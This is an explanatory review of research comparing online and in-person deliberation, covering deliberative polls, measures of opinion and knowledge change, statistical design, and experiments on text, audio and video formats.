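# Online and in-person, live and delayed deliberation: what the format does to opinions, knowledge and reasoning

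## What is being compared and how opinion change is measured

Deliberation is organised discussion in which people weigh reasons and information before giving their view. Governments, broadcasters and researchers convene such discussions among samples of ordinary citizens, usually to learn what the public would think about an issue that most people have barely considered. In the early decades, participants mostly met in person. Many now meet by video, and some talk by audio, type in a live chat or post messages over several days. Online events tend to be cheaper because organisers save on travel, venues and catering (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*). Finding out whether people learn as much online, argue as well and end up with the same opinions requires care about what differs between two events and what counts as a change.

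### The deliberative poll

In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues define deliberation as discussion in which people exchange relevant arguments from several sides, respond to one another and reconsider their own position with an open mind. Most political talk would not meet this definition. They treat deliberation as a matter of degree, with everyday conversation between like-minded and poorly informed people near the bottom. Researchers who want to study highly deliberative discussion therefore have to set up the conditions for it.

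The deliberative poll is the best-known way of doing so. It tries to find out what people would think with more information and more time, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, conceived it in 1988. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports that over 150 have been held so far, in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

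The first Deliberative Poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the procedure. Interviewers questioned a random sample of 869 British electors and invited them to a weekend event a few weeks later; 301 came. A briefing booklet laid out the main proposals with the arguments for and against each. On Saturday, participants spent four and a half hours in small groups with trained moderators and three hours questioning panels of experts. On Sunday, they questioned members of parliament from the three main parties for two hours and returned to their groups for another hour. They then filled in the same questionnaire as at the first interview.

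Under the Stanford guidelines that Gelauff and colleagues summarise, moderators in these events try to get everyone to speak, keep participants talking to each other and make sure both sides are heard. They must not share their own opinions, add outside information, correct false statements or take a show of hands. Participants do not have to reach agreement.

It is hard to isolate which part of a deliberation changes people's minds. Luskin and colleagues count everything between the first questionnaire and the last as a single treatment, including conversations in corridors and bars and the weeks before the event, when many participants start following the news on the subject. Only some of these elements remain when deliberation moves online.

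*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls to judge whether the influence language models have on users' political opinions in conversation is benign. That judgement requires a standard that people of different politics could accept, and people who disagree about the right answer may still regard the polling process as fair. In an experiment with 4,088 Americans, conversations with six models about 65 policy proposals tended to move average opinion in the same direction as four earlier deliberative polls had. At least one of those polls ran on Stanford's automated video platform, so the standard already depends partly on how online deliberation affects opinion.

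### Four features of a format

"Online versus in person" sounds like one difference and is usually several. Davies and Chandler (2011), in *Online Deliberation Design*, distinguish among other things whether participants share a location, whether they communicate at the same time, whether they use speech or text, and whether a moderator guides them. These choices are largely independent. A telephone call is live speech, a voicemail is delayed speech, and a chat room carries live text. "Format" here means the combination of place, timing, channel and kind of moderator, and the common combinations look like this:

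| Format | Place | Timing | Channel | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional deliberative poll | Same room | Live | Speech | Trained person |
| Video call with a facilitator | Apart | Live | Speech with video | Trained person |
| Automated video platform | Apart | Live | Speech with video | Software that runs the speaking queue, the timing and the prompts |
| Text chat | Apart | Live | Text | Person, software or none |
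| Message board | Apart | Delayed, over days or weeks | Text | Person, software or none |

Comparing a traditional poll with an automated video platform changes both the place and the moderator. Either change could cause a difference in opinions, and opposite effects could cancel out and leave no difference. Comparing a traditional poll with a message board changes all four features.

Length, group size and access to experts often vary as well. *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (Gastil, 2018) reviews a large American trial by Carman and colleagues that included a five-hour online deliberative poll in groups of 12 and a three-day in-person panel of 24. Panel members gained the most knowledge, but they also had by far the most time, so the result is weak evidence that meeting in person increases learning.

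A few differences come from the setting, and no design can remove them. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the Stanford platform, concede that they have not managed to reproduce the camaraderie of coffee breaks and shared meals online. Timing also affects who takes part, because a live event excludes people who are busy at that time and a delayed one loses people who forget to log in.

### What researchers measure

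The most common outcome measure is the net shift, which is the change in a group's average opinion from before to after deliberation. Gross change is the average amount individuals move, in either direction. It can be large even when the net shift is zero. Suppose ten people rate a proposed congestion charge from 0 to 10. After discussing it, four raise their rating by two points, four lower theirs by two, and two don't change theirs. The net shift is zero, but the gross change is 1.6 points because eight of the ten people moved by two points. If all ten had raised their rating by one point instead, the net shift would be larger and the gross change smaller, at one point each.

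Something close to the first case happened in Manchester. Average support for the death penalty went from 3.80 to 3.79 on a five-point scale, but 42 per cent of participants gave a different answer the second time. About 8 per cent switched between support and opposition.

Whether net or gross change matters more depends on the purpose. Han, Fishkin and Luskin, in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, give priority to net change, because a poll result that is the same before and after deliberation makes no difference to policy. Gross change is also useful for comparing formats, because a video discussion might produce the same net change as an in-person one while changing far fewer people's opinions.

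Gross change can overstate how many people changed their minds, because a respondent who ticks 6 one week and 7 the next may have reconsidered nothing. Random variation of this sort tends to cancel out in an average but adds to any count of individual movement, so some of those 42 per cent would probably have changed their answer without going to Manchester. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compares participants in two large online polls with people who only answered the surveys. It uses a rank correlation, which equals 1 if people keep the same order on the opinion scale and falls as they change places. The correlation was lower among the deliberators on 97 per cent of the questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other, which is good evidence that discussion changes people's relative positions more than random variation does. Answers in the survey-only group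 also drew closer together, without any discussion.

Knowledge gain is the rise in the share of factual questions that participants answer correctly. The Manchester questionnaire had eight true-or-false items, such as whether Britain had a larger prison population than any other country in Western Europe, and "don't know" counted as wrong. This common convention slightly overstates what people learn from deliberation, because a participant who has learned nothing but becomes confident enough to guess will be right half the time.

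Reasoning quality is the least precisely defined of the four outcomes. It covers how far contributions give reasons, answer other people and consider opposing views. Trained coders, software or the participants themselves may do the scoring. The Discourse Quality Index, an established scheme for coders, concentrates on the justifications people offer. Goyal and colleagues had a language model score 6,232 statements, and counted examples and anecdotes as justification when speakers used them to support a point. A group could score well on justification and still ignore every objection. Studies that report on "quality" may therefore measure different things.

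No outcome on this list shows directly that opinions have improved. Luskin, Sood and colleagues define the ideal as the attitude a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and accept that nobody ever observes it.

### Why a control group is still needed

People's answers drift between two surveys for reasons unconnected with deliberation. A scandal breaks, prices rise, or the first questionnaire sets them thinking. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in a control group that did not deliberate:

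Effect of a format = (average after − average before, in that format) − (average after − average before, in the control group)

Suppose support for some proposal rises by 0.9 points among people who met in a room, by 0.8 among people who met by video and by 0.5 in the control group. The effect of the room is 0.4 and the effect of video is 0.3. The difference between them is 0.1, and the control group plays no part in it:

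(0.9 − 0.5) − (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1

If a trial assigns people to formats at random and both discussions take place over the same period, anything else that moves opinion should affect both groups alike, so it does not affect the difference between them. The trial can therefore compare the two formats without a control group, but it cannot show that deliberation caused the shift they have in common. If a control group had also moved by 0.8, the formats would still differ by 0.1, but the video discussion would have had no effect.

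The comparison also depends on what the control group does. Grönlund and Herne note in *Experimental methods* that its members may only fill in two surveys, write down their thoughts alone, or talk without rules or a moderator, and that each choice isolates a different part of the treatment. In the Carman trial, the control group read the briefing materials but discussed nothing. Its share of correct answers rose by 8 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the three-day panel, which improved the most, so reading alone could account for nearly half of that panel's gain.

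Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if the people assigned turn up. Grönlund and Herne therefore advise assigning people to groups at random only after they arrive. In their own Finnish experiment on immigration, 207 of the 366 invited volunteers came, and opponents of immigration were more likely to stay away at the last moment. A trial comparing online and in-person deliberation can rarely follow this advice in full, because participants need to know beforehand whether to travel or join online. If different kinds of people drop out of each format, the groups will already differ when the discussion starts.

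### People in one group are not independent

Two hundred people in twenty discussion groups are not two hundred independent observations, because members of a group hear the same anecdotes and the same forceful speaker, so their opinions may move together. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) reports this pattern. After discussion, the average variance within groups fell from 12.49 to 8.79, while the groups moved further apart.

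Statisticians express the dependence as a correlation r, the share of the total variation in the outcome that lies between groups. For groups of m people, the variance of an average is larger than it would be with independent people by a factor known as the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With groups of ten and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The 200 participants therefore provide about as much information as 200 / 1.45 = 138 independent people, and the correct confidence interval is about 20 per cent wider than one that ignores the groups. The effective sample size would be the full 200 if the correlation were zero, and only 20 if it were 1, because all members of a group would then give the same answer.

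Most such correlations lie between 0.00 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, though that range comes from outside deliberation. At 0.20, the 200 people would provide only as much statistical information as 71 independent people. Correlations in moderated deliberation are probably towards the lower end, since Luskin, Sood and colleagues found only faint convergence within groups across 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls.

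Assigning people to formats individually does not prevent outcomes within a discussion group from being correlated. Candel and van Breukelen (2026) explain in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* that the correlation can arise later, from the interaction itself. Members of a control group who stay at home do not interact, so each counts as an independent observation. Gastil observes that most deliberation studies make claims about group discussion but test them on individuals, and significance tests that ignore grouping make results look more significant than they are.

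### "No significant difference" and equivalence

Comparisons of formats often find no statistically significant difference, which readers easily mistake for evidence that the formats work equally well. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* puts it, such a result is an absence of evidence for a difference, and it can occur even when a real difference exists if the sample is small or the answers vary a lot.

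If the invented example has 200 people in each format, in groups of ten, with a within-group correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 2.5 points for individual changes, the observed difference of 0.1 points between room and video has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.7. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with an advantage of 0.7 points for the room, which is more than the whole effect of deliberation in the example.

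Equivalence is a stronger claim because it requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a stated margin. *Replication of null results* traces the method for testing it to clinical trials, where researchers wanted to know whether a new treatment, typically cheaper or with fewer side effects, was practically as good as the established one. Replacing a hotel weekend with video raises much the same question. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure. The researcher sets the smallest difference that would matter, then runs two one-sided tests to see whether the data rule out a difference at least that large in favour of meeting in person, and one at least that large in favour of video. The researcher may call the formats equivalent only if the data rule out both. At the usual 5 per cent level, this amounts to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval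 for the difference lies wholly inside the margin.

Whether the formats count as equivalent then depends on the margin. With a margin of half a point, the invented trial just fails, and about 310 people per format would have been enough for it to pass. But half a point is a poor choice when in-person deliberation moves opinion by only 0.4, because a video format with no effect would count as equivalent. A margin of 0.2, half the in-person effect, is easier to defend, but it would require more than 1,200 people per format even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

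## Why the format might change what people conclude

Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion changes opinions, and the format could interfere with either. People may hear arguments they had not thought of. They may also learn where others stand and adjust their own view, to fit in or because they take a majority as a sign of who is right.

The social route can shift a group's average or leave it unchanged. Suppose seven of ten people rate a congestion charge at 8 out of 10 and three rate it at 2, an average of 6.2. If two of the three opponents join the majority, the average rises to 7.4. If everyone instead moves halfway towards the group average, opinions end up much closer together but the average stays at 6.2. By contrast, if new arguments change people's opinions, groups with the same briefing material should tend to move in the same direction, whatever the balance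 of opinion in each group at the start.

Arguments should have the least influence in live text chat, because people type more slowly than they talk, and in delayed discussions where participants don't read each other's posts. Social pressure should be weakest where people are anonymous and can't see anyone react. Deliberative polls already limit this pressure in every format, since moderators aren't allowed to take a show of hands and participants don't have to reach agreement. Moving such a poll online therefore removes less social pressure than moving a committee meeting online would.

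### Missing cues and the pressure to conform

When people meet in person, they can see who is nodding, who looks annoyed and often who has higher status. Text removes most of these cues. In *Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire (1984) expected members of groups that typed to participate more equally and feel less bound by the initial majority. They also expected members to be less likely to hold back extreme opinions, moving the group's decision further from its members' initial views.

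They tested this on groups of three students, using "choice dilemmas", a standard task in which people decide how good the odds must be before they recommend a risky option over a safe one. Each group had to reach consensus once in person, once by computer under their own names and once by computer anonymously. At the computer, members sat apart and could all type at the same time. In this experiment and two follow-ups, groups shifted further from their initial choices by computer than in person. They also took longer to agree, participated more equally, and swore at and insulted each other more.

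The larger shifts are hard to explain. The researchers analysed the discussions and found no difference between the formats in how often people took extreme positions or in whether groups settled matters by majority or by averaging. They concluded that they could not determine from their data whether the cause was poor coordination, the lack of a leader or a general loss of awareness of other people. The outcome was also a joint decision, whereas a deliberative poll measures individual opinions, which people may keep even when they agree to a group decision.

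*Deindividuation effects on normative and informational social influence within computer-mediated-communication*, a more recent experiment by Coppolino Perfumi, Bagnoli and colleagues, isolates the social route because participants saw a group's answers but no arguments. The 181 participants, most of them Italian students, answered questions online, and the group was in fact made up of bots. When the bots gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, conformity was only 1.4 per cent. It rose to 15.2 per cent when the task was to match words by meaning, and to 29.8 per cent when some of the words were invented. Policy questions that most people have barely considered are probably closer to the invented words than to the lines, so a majority could still have considerable influence online.

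Participants who appeared under their own names conformed more to the majority when they sat alone than when they shared a computer room. People on a video call are in a similar position, at home but identifiable. But the experiment had no condition in which the majority was physically present, so it cannot show whether people conform less online than in person.

### Group identity

A rival theory, the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), predicts that people conform more when they are hidden from each other. In this model, people who cannot see one another as individuals think of themselves more as members of a group, so they follow the group's norms more closely if the group matters to them.

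*The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) combined 23 results from 13 articles, with 2,042 participants. The average correlation between anonymity and conformity was 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.33 in experiments that hid people's faces or pictures, but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those that put people in separate rooms. If that pattern holds, seeing each other affects conformity more than sharing a room does, and video should differ little from meeting in person.

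However, the individual correlations behind this average varied widely, from −0.41 to 0.76, and chance variation between samples explained only about a quarter of the spread. In *Anonymity, Social Identification, and Online Social Influence*, 229 people read three arguments about abortion from either identifiable or unidentifiable writers. People who identified with the group were more influenced by it, but anonymity did not strengthen the effect.

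A discussion group of randomly chosen strangers has little identity of its own at first. If SIDE matters in deliberation, it probably works through identities people bring with them, such as party or religion. In an anonymous text discussion of a partisan issue, supporters of each party might move towards their own side's position. Measuring only the net shift could miss these opposite movements.

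### Hearing an opponent's voice

Text may also make opponents less persuasive. In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) recruited eight American voters during the 2016 presidential primaries and asked each to explain, both aloud and in writing, why they supported their candidate. Another 607 people then watched a video of one voter, listened to the audio, read a transcript, or read the written statement.

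Among people who disliked the voter's candidate, those who heard a voice judged the voter more rational and sophisticated than those who read did, by 0.46 standard deviations. They also averaged 2.49 on a persuasion index from 0 to 6, compared with 2.10 among those who read. That difference, 0.29 standard deviations, probably overstates how far opinions moved, because two of the index's four questions asked how hard the voter had thought and how rational the voter's beliefs were, much like the first measure. The other two relied on people's own reports of being persuaded.

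Adding video to the voice made no statistically significant difference in this experiment or in an earlier one on abortion, the war in Afghanistan and music. But in both, and in a third just before the general election, people who disagreed with the speaker gave slightly higher average ratings on the rationality scale with video than with audio alone. Video may therefore help a little, and the experiments do not show that audio alone works equally well.

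These were one-way messages lasting a few minutes, whereas in a real discussion a reader who finds an opponent's post unreasonable can ask what they meant. Still, the results are a reason to expect less movement between opposing sides in text. The choice-dilemma experiments found larger shifts in text, but both could be right, since a group under pressure to agree may move a long way without its members finding each other any more convincing.

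### Waiting, thinking and eating together

Only one person can usefully speak at a time. In a group of twelve that talks for an hour, an equal share is five minutes each, with the other 55 spent listening. Some people will forget their point or drop it because the conversation has moved on. In a text chat, all twelve can write at once, so more arguments should come out. Video calls have this problem as much as in-person meetings do, and a strict speaking queue could make it worse. Software can partly compensate. On the Stanford platform, Gelauff and colleagues use private prompts to encourage quiet participants to speak, some of which suggest arguments the group has neglected.

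The laboratory evidence that waiting matters is weak. In their second experiment, Kiesler and colleagues used software that forced people to take turns typing. Participants disliked it, but the results were much the same as when everyone could type at once. But waits are short in a group of three, and a larger group might have gained more from typing at the same time.

Delayed discussion gives people time to read, look things up and draft a reply, which ought to increase knowledge and produce better-supported arguments. But feedback is slower, so someone who misunderstands a post may not find out for a day, or ever. Kiesler and colleagues expected e-mail to be calmer than live chat and to lead to roughly the same decisions as talking in person. It was somewhat calmer, but the groups' decisions still shifted more than they did in person.

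Informal contact is the one thing every online format loses, including video. Participants who eat together and stay in the same hotel may come to like people they disagree with, and so listen to them more. In another Carnegie Mellon experiment that Kiesler and colleagues describe, pairs of strangers got to know each other either by computer or in person. Those who met in person felt more embarrassed but liked each other better.

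Time may make up for some of this. Walther and Burgoon (1992) assigned 96 people to groups of three that worked on three tasks over several weeks, either in person or through delayed computer messages. Relations in the computer groups became warmer and approached the level of the groups that met in person. A single two-hour online session may therefore be at a greater disadvantage than a series of sessions.

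Breaks at in-person events also let people from different discussion groups talk to one another. Arguments can then spread through the whole event, whereas online they may stay in the group where someone first made them. If so, the within-group correlation of opinions should be higher online.

### Did computer groups reach worse decisions?

It is hard to tell from a shift in opinion whether people have reasoned well, so many laboratory studies gave groups problems with better and worse answers. *Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making* (Baltes, Dickson and colleagues, 2002) is a meta-analysis of the research. According to Davies and Chandler's summary, groups that communicated by computer generally did worse than groups that met in person, on both objective measures and participants' own ratings.

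One common explanation is that text is too limited for complicated tasks. Davies and Chandler describe a family of theories in which people need rapid feedback and tone of voice when they disagree about what the problem is, but can manage without them when the task is simple. Most policy questions involve that kind of disagreement. If these theories are right, text should harm reasoning about such questions, and live video should harm it much less because it keeps both the feedback and the tone.

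*An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, a review published two years later, reported more favourable results for computers. It covers software that combines messaging with tools for making decisions, and the most common result was no difference from meeting in person. The electronic format did better in 29.2 per cent of comparisons overall, and in 46.4 per cent when groups made decisions through delayed messages. Groups that met in person reached more consensus and needed less time. Counting results this way doesn't account for how large each difference was or how many people took part, so the 46.4 per cent is at most weak evidence that extra time helps.

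Very little of this work involved video. One exception is Baker (2002), *The Effects Of Synchronous Collaborative Technologies On Decision Making*, which compared 64 teams working at a distance. The quality of their strategic decisions did not differ significantly between text and audio, but adding video to audio improved it significantly. Schroeder and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with most of the effect coming from hearing a voice and little from adding the picture. The two studies measured different things, and neither included a group meeting in the same room.

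### From student groups to moderated video

The choice-dilemma groups had three members, no moderator and no briefing material, and they had to agree on an answer to a hypothetical problem. Groups on the Stanford platform ideally have 8 to 15 members, who speak aloud about real policies and don't have to agree. A moderator or a speaking queue provides some of the order that the early computer groups lacked. Kiesler and colleagues doubted how far their findings would apply to systems with sound or pictures, and suspected that adding a telephone line would bring the results closer to those of in-person meetings.

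The old experiments are therefore a better guide to text chat than to video, and even for text they are a better guide to group decisions than to private opinions. Video restores voices and faces, so most of the mechanisms above give little reason to expect it to differ from meeting in person. The main exception is that participants lose informal contact. The table gives the predictions for each mechanism, compared with meeting in person.

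| Mechanism | Formats affected | Net shift | Knowledge gain | Reasoning quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker pressure to conform | Text, especially anonymous | Less movement towards the initial majority | Little change | More viewpoints expressed |
| Stronger group identity | Anonymous text on partisan issues | Near zero if opposing sides move apart | Little change | Less consideration of the other side |
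| No voices | All text | Smaller | Little change | Less respect for opponents, more insults |
| No waiting for a turn | Text in larger groups | Larger | Larger | More arguments, fewer direct replies |
| More time to read and think | Delayed text | Larger, if people read the posts | Larger | Better-supported arguments, slower correction of misunderstandings |
| No informal contact | All online formats, including video | Smaller | Slightly smaller | Less willingness to listen to opponents |

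## Early comparisons using text chat and voice chat

Researchers began comparing online and in-person deliberation before most households could make video calls. Some online groups talked through headsets without seeing each other, and others typed. The best-known comparison had hundreds of participants from across the United States, but it recruited different people for each format, which makes its results hard to interpret.

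### Two polls on American foreign policy

*Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, 2004) compared the first online deliberative poll with a traditional one on the same subject, both held shortly before the invasion of Iraq. For the traditional poll, 340 people in 24 groups spent a weekend in Philadelphia in January 2003. For the online poll, 280 people in 15 groups talked from home for an hour twice a week over four weeks. Both polls used trained moderators and the same briefing documents.

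The online groups used voice because the researchers feared that typing would put off less literate participants and make it harder for people to warm to each other. Participants asked for the microphone, and the software showed who was speaking and who was waiting. About a third of participants had no home computer with internet access, according to Stanford University's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues*, so the organisers gave them one.

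Luskin and colleagues combined the survey questions into nine indices scored from 0 to 1. An asterisk marks a shift that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Index | In person, before | In person, after | Shift | Online, before | Online, after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment | 0.778 | 0.771 | −0.007 | 0.686 | 0.715 | 0.029* |
| Fighting terrorism | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.021* | 0.805 | 0.800 | −0.005 |
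| Human rights | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.026* | 0.584 | 0.630 | 0.046* |
| Working with other countries | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.053* | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| Fighting poverty and disease | 0.589 | 0.683 | 0.094* | 0.448 | 0.478 | 0.030* |
| Involvement in world affairs | 0.744 | 0.849 | 0.105* | 0.665 | 0.684 | 0.019 |
| Foreign aid spending | 0.478 | 0.724 | 0.246* | 0.312 | 0.411 | 0.098* |
| Promoting democracy | 0.633 | 0.687 | 0.054* | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.025* |
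| Free trade | 0.492 | 0.478 | −0.014 | 0.348 | 0.396 | 0.047* |

Four of the nine indices rose significantly in both formats, and none moved significantly in opposite directions. Luskin and colleagues call the pattern strikingly similar, which is fair for the direction of the shifts but not for their size. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.069 in person and 0.035 online, and the two formats differed significantly on eight indices.

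The size of the change mattered on foreign aid. Participants said whether spending should be cut (scored 0), left alone (0.5) or raised (1). In Philadelphia, the average went from just below the middle to well above it. Online, it rose to only 0.411, so people who wanted cuts still outnumbered people who wanted increases. Although both groups moved towards more aid, a government using these results to learn what an informed public wanted would have got opposite answers.

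Participants also learned less online. On nine factual questions that both groups answered, the share of correct answers rose from 35 to 47 per cent in person and from 37 to 41 per cent online. That is an average gain of about one correct answer per person in Philadelphia and a third of one online.

However, opinion change was more closely tied to knowledge online than in person. If learning drives the shifts, the people who know most at the end should have moved furthest in the direction of the overall shift. This pattern was statistically significant for five of the six indices that shifted online, but for only one of the seven that shifted in person. Luskin and colleagues suspect that the in-person groups in Philadelphia talked mostly about the coming war, which few of the knowledge questions covered.

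### What separate recruitment does to the comparison

The Philadelphia participants came from a new random sample. The online participants belonged to a standing panel run by the survey company Knowledge Networks and had already agreed to answer regular surveys online. Nobody assigned people to a format, and the two groups held different views from the start. On seven of the nine indices, the online group began between 0.08 and 0.17 lower, a gap larger than most of the shifts that followed.

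Comparing shifts instead of final opinions removes this initial gap, but not differences in how people respond to discussion. Someone willing to travel to Philadelphia for a weekend may be more curious about foreign policy, or more easily influenced by others, than someone who joins a call from home. If so, the Philadelphia group would have shifted further in any format. The online group usually started lower on the scale and had more room to rise, so a lack of room can't explain its smaller shifts.

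The control groups don't solve the problem. The in-person control group answered the questions only once, after the event, so any difference between it and the in-person participants includes whatever difference existed beforehand. On human rights, these participants finished 0.062 above the control group, but at their first interview they were already 0.036 above its later score. Unless public opinion changed in the meantime, more than half of the apparent effect existed before anyone deliberated. The online control group was a much better match because it came from the same panel as the online participants. It finished at 0.583, and the participants had started at 0.584.

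When Luskin and colleagues compared participants with these control groups, the formats differed significantly on only one of six indices. However, the in-person control group never answered the question on foreign aid spending, where the gap between formats was largest, so this result may be too favorable to online deliberation.

The polls also differed in their experts and their timetable. Online discussion took place in eight separate hours, with a Christmas break, and the experts' answers appeared on a website. In a later abstract for *Online versus Face-to-Face Deliberation*, Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar describe the online version as the weaker treatment and expect its effects to be similar but smaller. A weaker treatment is the most natural explanation of the numbers, but differences between the participants could have produced the same result.

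A Finnish comparison has a similar weakness. In *The challenge of deliberative democracy online*, Grönlund, Strandberg and Himmelroos (2009) surveyed a random sample of adults and invited them to deliberate in person. Participants met in 12 groups of about a dozen to discuss whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. The researchers later repeated the exercise in a virtual environment and found that knowledge and opinions developed in much the same way. But because the two events took place at different times, news about energy could have hidden or created a difference between the formats. Similar results also don't establish that the formats are equivalent.

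### Voice chat and a shared room in Pittsburgh

The Virtual Agora Project avoided separate recruitment by bringing everyone to the same campus. Muhlberger (2005) reports in *The Virtual Agora Project* that 568 Pittsburgh residents each came to Carnegie Mellon University for one eight-hour day in July 2004 to consider what the city should do about its half-empty schools. They all answered a questionnaire and read about the issue for 40 minutes. The organisers then assigned some to talk in a room for 90 minutes, some to talk by live audio, and a control group to keep reading and thinking alone. In the afternoon, everyone read again and returned to their assigned activity.

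People joined a condition only after they had arrived, so the format could not affect who took part. The comparison is also narrower than most, because people in the audio groups had travelled to the campus too. It tests whether hearing people through a computer differs from sitting with them, but not what else changes when participants stay at home.

Average opinion on the four school policies did not differ significantly between people who had discussed them and people who had only read about them. Average opinion did change substantially during the day, which Muhlberger attributes to the reading. But discussion, both in person and by audio, moved individuals towards the average of their own group. This fits the social explanation of opinion change, though people may also converge because they hear the same arguments.

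The results for knowledge are similar. Muhlberger and Weber (2006), in *Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project*, scored participants from 0 to 100 on 12 questions about the schools, and the average was 73. Compared with the control group, discussion in the room raised the score by 1.4 points and discussion by audio lowered it by 0.4. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors, are about −2.0 to 4.7 for the room and −4.2 to 3.4 for audio, so a gain of more than five points from either format is unlikely.

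Discussion may still have taught people something. The control group spent the same time with the reading material, and the questions came from similar reports, so the test compared discussion with extra study of the material. But if people pick up facts mainly by reading, the online participants in the 2003 foreign-policy polls may have learned less because they read less at home, and the voice software may have had little to do with it.

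The audio and in-person groups differed in how often people admitted that they had held back information or used bad arguments to strengthen their case. In half of the experiment, participants were reminded that they were citizens by an American flag in the room and the word "Citizen" on their name tags or beside their names on screen. Without these reminders, people in the audio groups made such admissions more often than people who met in person, but with them there was no significant difference. Muhlberger suggests, in line with the SIDE theory described earlier, that people online think of themselves as individuals unless something reminds them of a shared identity. However, the measure relies on people admitting what they did, and they may find it easier to admit to manipulating strangers they haven't met.

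### What 51 students can show about text chat

Neither of these American projects used text. In *Online vs. Face-to-Face Deliberation*, Min (2007) compared text chat with in-person discussion among 81 students at a large midwestern university, randomly assigning 27 to meet in person, 24 to use text chat and 30 to a control group. The topic was whether students should be allowed to carry concealed handguns on campus. The same moderator led three 90-minute discussions in each format. The chat participants used their real names and sat scattered around a computer lab, facing different directions.

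Afterwards, students who had met in person answered an average of 5.70 of seven factual questions correctly, those who had typed answered 5.83, and the control group answered 3.90. The control group had read nothing, so these gains of almost two questions combine the effects of reading and discussion. Reading may account for most of the gains, judging by the evidence from Pittsburgh.

Min reports the standard deviations, which makes it possible to work out how large a difference between the formats the experiment could have found. The pooled standard deviation is 0.98 questions, so the standard error of the difference is

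0.98 × √(1/27 + 1/24) = 0.27

To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance, a true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 0.8 questions. If people learned half a question less by text chat than in person, a shortfall of more than a quarter of the in-person gain, the experiment would probably have missed it. Similarity among people in the same group makes differences even harder to detect, and with only three groups per format, one unusual group could change the result. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 250 people per format, even if group members were fully independent.

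The text groups scored slightly higher than the in-person groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which ignores the clustering of participants within groups, runs from 0.4 questions in favour of in-person discussion to 0.7 in favour of text. Because the gains were so large, even these data make it unlikely that text chat removed most of the benefit.

The experiment provides much less evidence about opinions. Almost everyone opposed handguns on campus at the start. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 meant strong opposition, the average went from 1.52 to 1.41 in person and from 2.13 to 2.17 in text. If every student in the in-person groups had ended up strongly opposed, their average would have fallen by only 0.52, so they had hardly any room to move further in the direction they already leaned. Only 13 of the 51 students changed their answer, and most of those became more extreme.

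The different starting averages may be due to chance, but some students did not turn up or switched sessions at the last minute, which weakens the random assignment. Min concluded from a randomisation test that the assignment had worked. However, the test showed that outcomes differed between the three conditions by more than chance would explain, and it could not show that the students in each condition had been alike beforehand.

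Min also found that only the in-person groups were significantly more willing than the control group to take part in school politics. But the in-person and online groups differed from each other by 0.98 points on a scale from 4 to 28, with a standard error of about 1.06, so the experiment provides no real evidence that the two formats affect willingness differently.

The clearest contrast was in how students rated the discussion. Students who met in person gave an average of 6.22 out of 7 when asked whether participants had respected other views, while those who typed gave 4.96. This fits the experiments by Schroeder and colleagues in which people judged an opponent less favourably when they could not hear the opponent's voice.

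### Fewer disagreements in text chat

*Context and Medium Matter* (Stromer-Galley, Bryant and Bimber, 2015) found that people argued less when they typed than when they met in person, although the lower respect in text chat suggests the opposite. The study randomly assigned 70 students to groups of seven that either met around a table or used a live text chat to discuss clean air policy and police searches of cars. A researcher kept time and kept the groups on task, and no group had to reach a decision. Because of recording failures and a lost transcript, only four groups in each format could be analyzed, and one of the in-person groups had only half its discussion available.

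The researchers sorted the disagreements in the transcripts into polite ones, softened by phrases such as "I agree, but", and bold ones, such as "you're wrong". The chat groups disagreed less often and less boldly, and dropped their disagreements sooner. The two most outspoken in-person groups produced 40 and 18 bold disagreements, while no chat group produced more than 14. But chat participants swore more than in-person participants when they disagreed, as Kiesler and colleagues had found in the 1980s.

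The transcripts suggest why. Everyone could type at once, so several conversations ran through the same window. In one group, a student objected that something wasn't true. He could have meant any of at least three recent messages, but nobody asked which. In another, a student who had been defending an unpopular view about searches complained of being confused by so many questions at once. Two chat groups started voting to find out what everyone thought, and in one of them votes made up 28 per cent of all messages. Chat participants couldn't nod to show agreement, as people around a table could, so their silence doesn't mean that they agreed. This matters when judging a group's reasoning from its transcript.

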